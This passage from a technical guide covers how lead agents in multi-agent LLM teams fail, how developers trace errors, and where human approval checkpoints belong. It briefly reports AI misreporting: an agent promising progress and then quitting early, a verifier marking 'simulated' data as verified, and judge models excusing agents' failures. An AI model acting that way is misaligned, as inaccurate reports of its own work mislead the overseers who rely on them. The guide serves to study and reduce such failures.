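An agent working on an open-ended goal can't always tell when it has finished. Kozobarich describes Village agents that were planning a scavenger hunt for human players and, within five minutes, expanded it to include buried time capsules, environmental sensors and events across 24 time zones. Another agent, Sonnet 4.5, kept promising to make progress and then quit 80 minutes early. A stop condition should therefore be something a program can test, such as "every office's total matches its order file".

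A team also needs conditions for abandoning a search. When a file is missing, the harness could check a log for who created it, when, and whether it ever had any contents. For the mailing list, the harness would have found that Sonnet had created an empty file at o3's request. After two failed attempts to find the data, the harness should mark the claim as unsupported and ask a person.

Conversations between the lead and its workers need a limit too. The harness can end an exchange after ten messages in a row with no new task, result or question. This would have stopped the overnight conversation between Cash and Claudius much earlier.

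### Put people where mistakes become permanent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), notes that a harness can include approval checkpoints, which limit what an agent can decide and do by itself. It also warns that oversight can become overloaded faster than people can intervene, so a checkpoint on every action would probably lead to rubber-stamping.

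Their framework suggests where checkpoints matter most. It divides systems into three tiers:

- Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent.
- Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment and agree on its rules.
- In open environments, agents use public infrastructure that no central authority governs.

In the first tier, a developer who discovers a false figure can correct every file and memory that contains it. In the other two, another organisation's agents may already have stored the figure, and the developer can't edit their memories. The best place for a checkpoint is therefore just before a claim, payment or instruction leaves the organisation.

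Some decisions can stay outside the lead's control permanently. Andon Labs now runs several businesses in which a lead agent acts as CEO, according to Fortune (2026). At its San Francisco shop, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. Luna's mistakes can still make their work harder but shouldn't affect their wages.

For the sales forecast, the lead could publish the daily internal update without approval. A person would approve stock orders, figures for investors, any change to how the team counts sales, and the first forecast after a new plan. Each approval request should list the assumptions that have changed since the last approval, with their sources, so that the person can check the new exchange rate without rereading two months of notes. The dispute over the Osaka order went to the user because a worker escalated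 it, but no worker would have escalated the stale exchange rate, since they all took it from the same file.

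## Tracing a failure back to the lead agent

When no worker escalates a mistake, the user often finds it first, and the developer has to work backwards from a wrong result. Suppose the original sales report gives a total of 4 million dollars and the user's accountant gets 4.1 million. The error appears in the final report, but it began much earlier, when the lead wrote the sentence about dollars. If the developer corrects only the report, the same error will probably return next quarter.

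### A procedure for finding the origin

Researchers call this failure attribution. A failed run usually contains several mistakes, so the developer needs a rule for choosing among them. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) look for the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. They choose the earliest step because a later correction can also save a run. The lead could have rescued the sales report by acting on worker 4's remark about currencies, but its briefs would still have been wrong.

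1. Find the symptom, meaning the output in which the failure became visible, and check that an agent actually produced it.
2. Walk back. For each wrong statement, find the message or file it came from, and continue until you reach a step whose input didn't contain the error.
3. Label that step. It is a plan error if the lead assumed or decided something wrong, and a brief error if the plan was right but the text sent to a worker wasn't. It is a worker error if the brief was right, and a synthesis error if the reports were right and the answer wasn't. A review error is one the reviewer introduced, for example by rejecting correct work. If no agent made the mistake, label it a harness error.
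4. Restore the run to just before that step, correct only that step, and let the team continue. Do this several times, and replay the unchanged step equally often, because a failed run sometimes succeeds on a second try. If the corrected runs don't do clearly better, the label is probably wrong or the run had more than one cause.

### Which MAST failure modes belong to a lead

Several later studies label failures with MAST, a taxonomy introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six experts read about 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and sorted the failures into 14 modes. Three annotators then refined the definitions until they agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). OpenAI's o1 model applied the labels to 1,642 traces from seven systems, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77.

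MAST describes behaviour and doesn't assign modes to roles. The last column below gives the form each mode would take in a lead.

| Failure mode | Share of failures | In a lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **System design issues** | **44.2%** | |
| 1.1 Disobeys the task specification | 11.8% | Plans something the user didn't ask for |
| 1.2 Disobeys its role | 1.5% | Does a worker's job itself |
| 1.3 Repeats steps | 15.7% | Assigns finished work again |
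| 1.4 Loses conversation history | 2.8% | Plans without a constraint the user stated |
| 1.5 Doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4% | Keeps assigning work after the job is done |
| **Inter-agent misalignment** | **32.3%** | |
| 2.1 Resets the conversation | 2.2% | Throws away progress when it replans |
| 2.2 Doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% | Guesses the currency |
| 2.3 Derails from the task | 7.4% | Sends the team after a side issue |
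| 2.4 Withholds information | 0.85% | Leaves a known fact out of a brief |
| 2.5 Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | Drops a challenge |
| 2.6 Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% | Doubts a figure and uses it anyway |
| **Task verification** | **23.5%** | |
| 3.1 Stops too early | 6.2% | Answers before the reports are in |
| 3.2 Checks nothing or too little | 8.2% | Accepts a report without testing it |
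| 3.3 Checks incorrectly | 9.1% | Approves a wrong result |

Modes 1.4, 1.5, 2.2, 2.5 and 3.1 fit a lead best, because the lead usually holds the user's request, receives the reports and decides when to finish. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) uses delegation-specific names for two of them, "silent lead" (closest to mode 2.2) and "delegation without integration" (closest to mode 2.5).

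The low share for mode 2.5 is poor evidence that leads listen to workers, because a lead can't ignore a challenge that no worker raises. MAST also has no separate mode for cases where an agent gives up a correct objection under pressure from the team. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies such a case as communication breakdown.

A label can also point to the wrong agent. In one of Cemri and colleagues' traces, a supervisor told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent read documentation giving the phone number as the username, tried the email address anyway, and reported only that the credentials were incorrect. Cemri and colleagues label this as the phone agent withholding information, though they add that the supervisor failed to ask. Under the decisive-error rule, the failure originated in the supervisor's instruction.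 Fuller reports from the phone agent would help, but the supervisor could make the same kind of mistake in its next brief.

Cemri and colleagues' repairs to ChatDev, a simulated software company, support giving a lead agent some authority and checking the result against the user's goal. The product chief sometimes ended a conversation before the CEO agent had agreed, and giving the CEO the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%. The existing reviewers often checked little more than whether the code compiled, and adding a check of the program against the high-level objective raised the success rate by 15.6%. These tests used GPT-4o, so the gains may not be the same size with current models.

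A failure mode that appears in a failed run didn't necessarily cause the failure. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful runs with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Because successful runs can contain the same mistake, the procedure ends with a replay.

### How well models name the agent and the step

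Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs in which people labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step. It has 58 runs by Magentic-One and 126 by teams in which a manager assembles a group of experts. The best results from automated tools were 53.5% accuracy in naming the agent and 14.2% in naming the step.

Zhang and colleagues published those scores in 2025, and newer models may do much better. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a judge running on GPT-5.2 Codex investigated failures on agent benchmarks and could run code and tests. It agreed with people at a kappa of 0.833, close to the agreement between people. These scores aren't comparable with those from Who&When because the tasks differ. Weaker models tended to attribute the agent's failure to the benchmark task and wrote plausible excuses for the agent. A lead's own model might excuse its plan in the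 same way when asked why the run failed.

The human labels in Who&When are debatable too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the study of 95 failed runs, compared the step that humans labelled with the earliest error that led to each failure. Of 88 runs, the two steps matched in 40. The earliest error came before the labelled step in 37 runs, by a median of three steps, and after it in 11. When it came before, the plan or fact sheet usually already contained the false assumption that the labelled agent acted on. The lead probably caused some of the failures that this benchmark attributes to workers.

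In other runs, neither the lead nor another agent caused the failure. A scan of the raw traces found that 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs crashed when the model provider's content filter blocked the lead's call for its progress ledger. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed the lead for 4 of the 25 and another agent, mostly the web surfer, for the other 21.

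Ordinary software bugs can also look like mistakes by the lead agent. In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) analysed 944 problems reported in 21 projects. Problems with orchestration and execution were the most common. In one case, a manager agent sent structured data where the software expected plain text. Fixing that format would be more reliable than any change to the manager's brief.

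### Noticing an error without removing it

The error entered early in the 95 failed runs. In the Who&When runs, the median entry point was 18% of the way through. The median path from origin to symptom had five hops, each a point where an agent reused the false belief or passed it on. In Magentic-One's runs, the failure became visible a median of 18 steps after the error entered, compared with 5 for the teams of experts.

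| What happened before the failure | All 95 runs | Magentic-One's 29 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trace contained evidence against the error | 72% | 90% |
| An agent, tool or check flagged a problem | 31% | 41% |
| A response fully removed the error | 0% | 0% |

Evidence existed in 68 of the 95 runs, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input, but the agent never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

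Workers rarely corrected each other. Of the 29 runs in which something flagged a problem, the erring agent or its lead flagged it in 17, a tool or verifier in 9, and another agent in 3.

Detecting that a team is stuck doesn't identify the cause. Magentic-One's ledger detects loops, but the lead responded by trying a different step without giving up the false belief behind the loop, and the team then got stuck again in a new way. To correct an error, the harness has to remove the false statement from the plan, the ledger, the briefs and the agents' memories. Restarting from an earlier saved state isn't enough if that state already contains the false plan. The researchers judged that restoring the agent's own state would have sufficed in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, they judged that the fault lay in the plan, the brief or a stopping rule, and the restored run would have repeated the fault.

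The researchers also judged that an independent reviewer reading the unused evidence could have addressed the fault in 74% of runs, and that a task definition fixed at the start could have done so in 67%. Nobody reran the teams with these controls, so the percentages only estimate how often each control had a chance to help. Claude annotated the runs. The researchers checked by hand the 11 cases in which Claude placed the origin of the failure later than the human label did, but they report no systematic human check of its annotations. With only 29 Magentic-One runs, the true rate of detection could be from about 26% to 59%.

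### Repair by peers and intervention by the lead

Because all 95 runs failed, they can't show how often a team recovers. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, searched 1,828 traces of successful and failed runs for implicit failures, which are local errors that didn't decide the outcome by themselves. They found at least one in 54.3% of successful runs and 75.2% of failed ones.

| What happened to the error | Share of 3,044 errors |
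| --- | --- |
| The agent that made it corrected it | 20.3% |
| The agent that made it found another route | 14.3% |
| The lead or a planner redirected the work | 9.8% |
| Another worker or reviewer repaired it | 1.4% |
| Nobody repaired it and later steps built on it | 17.6% |
| It had little effect, or the trace shows little about it | 36.6% |

Leads intervened about seven times as often as peers repaired an error. In one Magentic-One run, a worker failed to download a video, and the lead sent the web surfer to look for the information instead. This is an advantage of having a lead, but it offers less protection when the lead makes the error. The lead then has to correct itself or accept a correction from a worker, and repair by another agent was the rarest outcome in the table, at 1.4%. That rate may be low partly because peers had few chances to repair errors. About a third of the traces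 come from MathChat, which pairs one assistant with a proxy that relays results.

The same researchers tested repairs by replaying failed runs. They restored each run to the point just before an error, then continued it once with the original step and once with a corrected one. The table shows the share of failed runs that succeeded on replay.

| System and questions | Step unchanged | Step corrected |
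| --- | --- | --- |
| MetaGPT, general knowledge | 1.0% | 47.2% |
| MathChat, general knowledge | 1.0% | 42.0% |
| MathChat, school mathematics | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| Magentic-One, assistant tasks | 2.7% | 7.6% |

On school mathematics, 42.1% of the failed runs succeeded when replayed without any correction, so a developer who replayed only the corrected version would have greatly overestimated the correction's effect. For Magentic-One, the gain of 4.9 points could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −2.9 to 12.8. Correcting one local step may do little in a long run if a false belief stays in the ledger, though the experiment didn't test that explanation.

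### Runs with several errors

In 34 of the 95 failed runs, a second, independent fault contributed to the failure. Correcting only the lead's mistake in such a run wouldn't make it succeed, so the developer might wrongly rule out the lead as a cause.

*EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) maps which kinds of error tend to cause others. It draws an arrow from error A to error B if A usually comes first and B is more common in runs that contain A. Suppose 30 of 40 runs with an unsourced assumption also have a failed check, but only 15 of 60 runs without one do. The rate of failed checks is 75% with the assumption and 25% without it, a difference of 0.5. If the assumption comes first in 24 of the 30 runs with both errors, its precedence is 0.8. The arrow's weight is the geometric mean of the difference and the precedence, √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.63.

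A correlation like this could have another cause, so Hou and colleagues test some of the map's arrows. They rewrite the step containing error A, keep every tool result unchanged, let the agent continue, and see whether error B disappears. A model then reads a trace, lists the errors it finds, and looks again for errors that the map predicts will follow.

On a benchmark of traces with several labelled errors each, this raised GPT-OSS-120B's score for naming the kinds of error from 25.8 to 37.2 out of 100. Its score for naming both the kind and the location rose only from 4.6 to 9.5, which is too low for a developer to rely on. Hou and colleagues built the map from all the annotated traces, including the test traces, so it may fit new systems less well. A developer can still use the method by repairing the upstream error first and checking which later errors remain.

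### A judge that counted dissent as hallucination

Developers often use a language model to count the false statements a team of agents makes. Such a judge can mistake an objection for an error if it doesn't account for who is making the claim. In a preprint posted in June 2026, Rodrigues reported that letting agents read all of each other's outputs raised their hallucination rate from 0.492 to 0.658, an effect he called contamination. He withdrew the claim in a later paper, *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026), after finding that his judge had made this mistake.

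The agents were planning a trip, and the experiment gave the booking agent a false destination. The judge flagged every statement that contradicted the facts. An agent that wrote "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" could therefore lose points for mentioning Lisbon. Rodrigues could no longer re-score the runs behind the preprint, because he had saved only the judge's summaries. He used 1,832 outputs from an unpublished revision, in which sharing had seemed to raise the rate by 0.265. Three models from different companies labelled each fact according to whether the output asserted a wrong value or attributed it to another source. The total that the first judge measured is

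mentions of wrong values = wrong values asserted + wrong values attributed to others.

When only asserted values are counted, sharing changed the rate by −0.02 (95% interval −0.046 to +0.004). Of the 50 outputs by teammates who had seen the false destination, 49 attributed it to someone else and one gave the correct destination. The agents had been instructed to flag discrepancies, so teams without that instruction may report fewer. Some agents may still have adopted false values. With Llama agents, 2 of 40 outputs asserted the wrong destination, and a later test found a small increase when cases counted by either of two judges were included. Humans have not yet checked the labels.

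In the sales job, the first kind of judge would penalise worker 4 for writing "The brief states that all amounts are in US dollars, but the currency column lists three currencies." It would not penalise worker 3, which silently converted its yen and returned a correct figure. A developer who used that score to choose prompts or train workers would favour workers that don't report errors in the brief. The judge would also be poor at tracing errors, since it could blame the worker that reported a mistake for making it.

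### The sales report, traced

Suppose the developer traces the report with the total of 4 million dollars. The numbers below are invented. Each row covers ten replays in which only that step was repaired.

| Step | What the trace contains | Label | Correct total, of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 | The harness compacts the history and loses the remark about currencies | Harness | 9 |
| 32 | The lead plans the report in dollars without a source | Plan | 9 |
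| 33 | The lead writes "All amounts are in US dollars" in five briefs | Brief | 6 |
| 41 | Worker 3 converts yen and doesn't mention it | Worker | 4 |
| 52 | The lead leaves out worker 4's remark about three currencies | Synthesis | 4 |
| 55 | The reviewer checks the sums but not the currency | Review | 5 |
| None | The team continues from step 31 unchanged | | 1 |

The table includes the worker's and reviewer's steps because repairing them might have made the run succeed, but the failure didn't start at either step. Repairing the briefs helps less than repairing the plan because worker 2's file still has no currency sign, and the lead may still treat its amounts as dollars when it merges the totals. With ten replays, 4 successes against 1 could easily be due to chance, but 9 against 1 is a clear difference.

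The decisive error is the loss of the remark at step 31, and the lead's plan is the earliest mistake by an agent. Without the remark, the lead lacked a fact and made a false assumption instead of asking. The rewritten sales brief addresses both errors, because the harness attaches the user's first message and the lead marks any assumption that has no source.

### Four measures to keep

A trace explains one failure. To see whether a team is getting better at correcting its lead, a developer should also track four measures across many runs.

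| Measure | How to calculate it | In the sales run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Challenge rate | Workers that objected, divided by workers that had evidence against a false premise | 1 of 2: worker 4 objected and worker 3 didn't |
| Acceptance rate | Correct challenges that changed the plan, divided by all correct challenges | 0 of 1 |
| Share of findings used | Reported findings that reached the answer, divided by all reported findings | 4 of 5: three totals and the refund list, but not the remark about currencies |
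| Hops to detection | Handoffs between the lead's mistake and the first objection or failed check | 2: from plan to brief, and from brief to worker 4's report |

The first two correspond roughly to c and a in the earlier probability model, except that the challenge rate leaves out workers with no evidence. The developer can measure them on the same jobs with planted premises, and should count false objections to sound plans separately.

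The team can fail even when the lead uses most of the findings, as it did here with 80%, so the developer should read the findings that the lead dropped. The developer should record hops to correction as well as hops to detection. In the sales run, worker 4 flagged the problem after two hops, but the error stayed in the report until the accountant found it.
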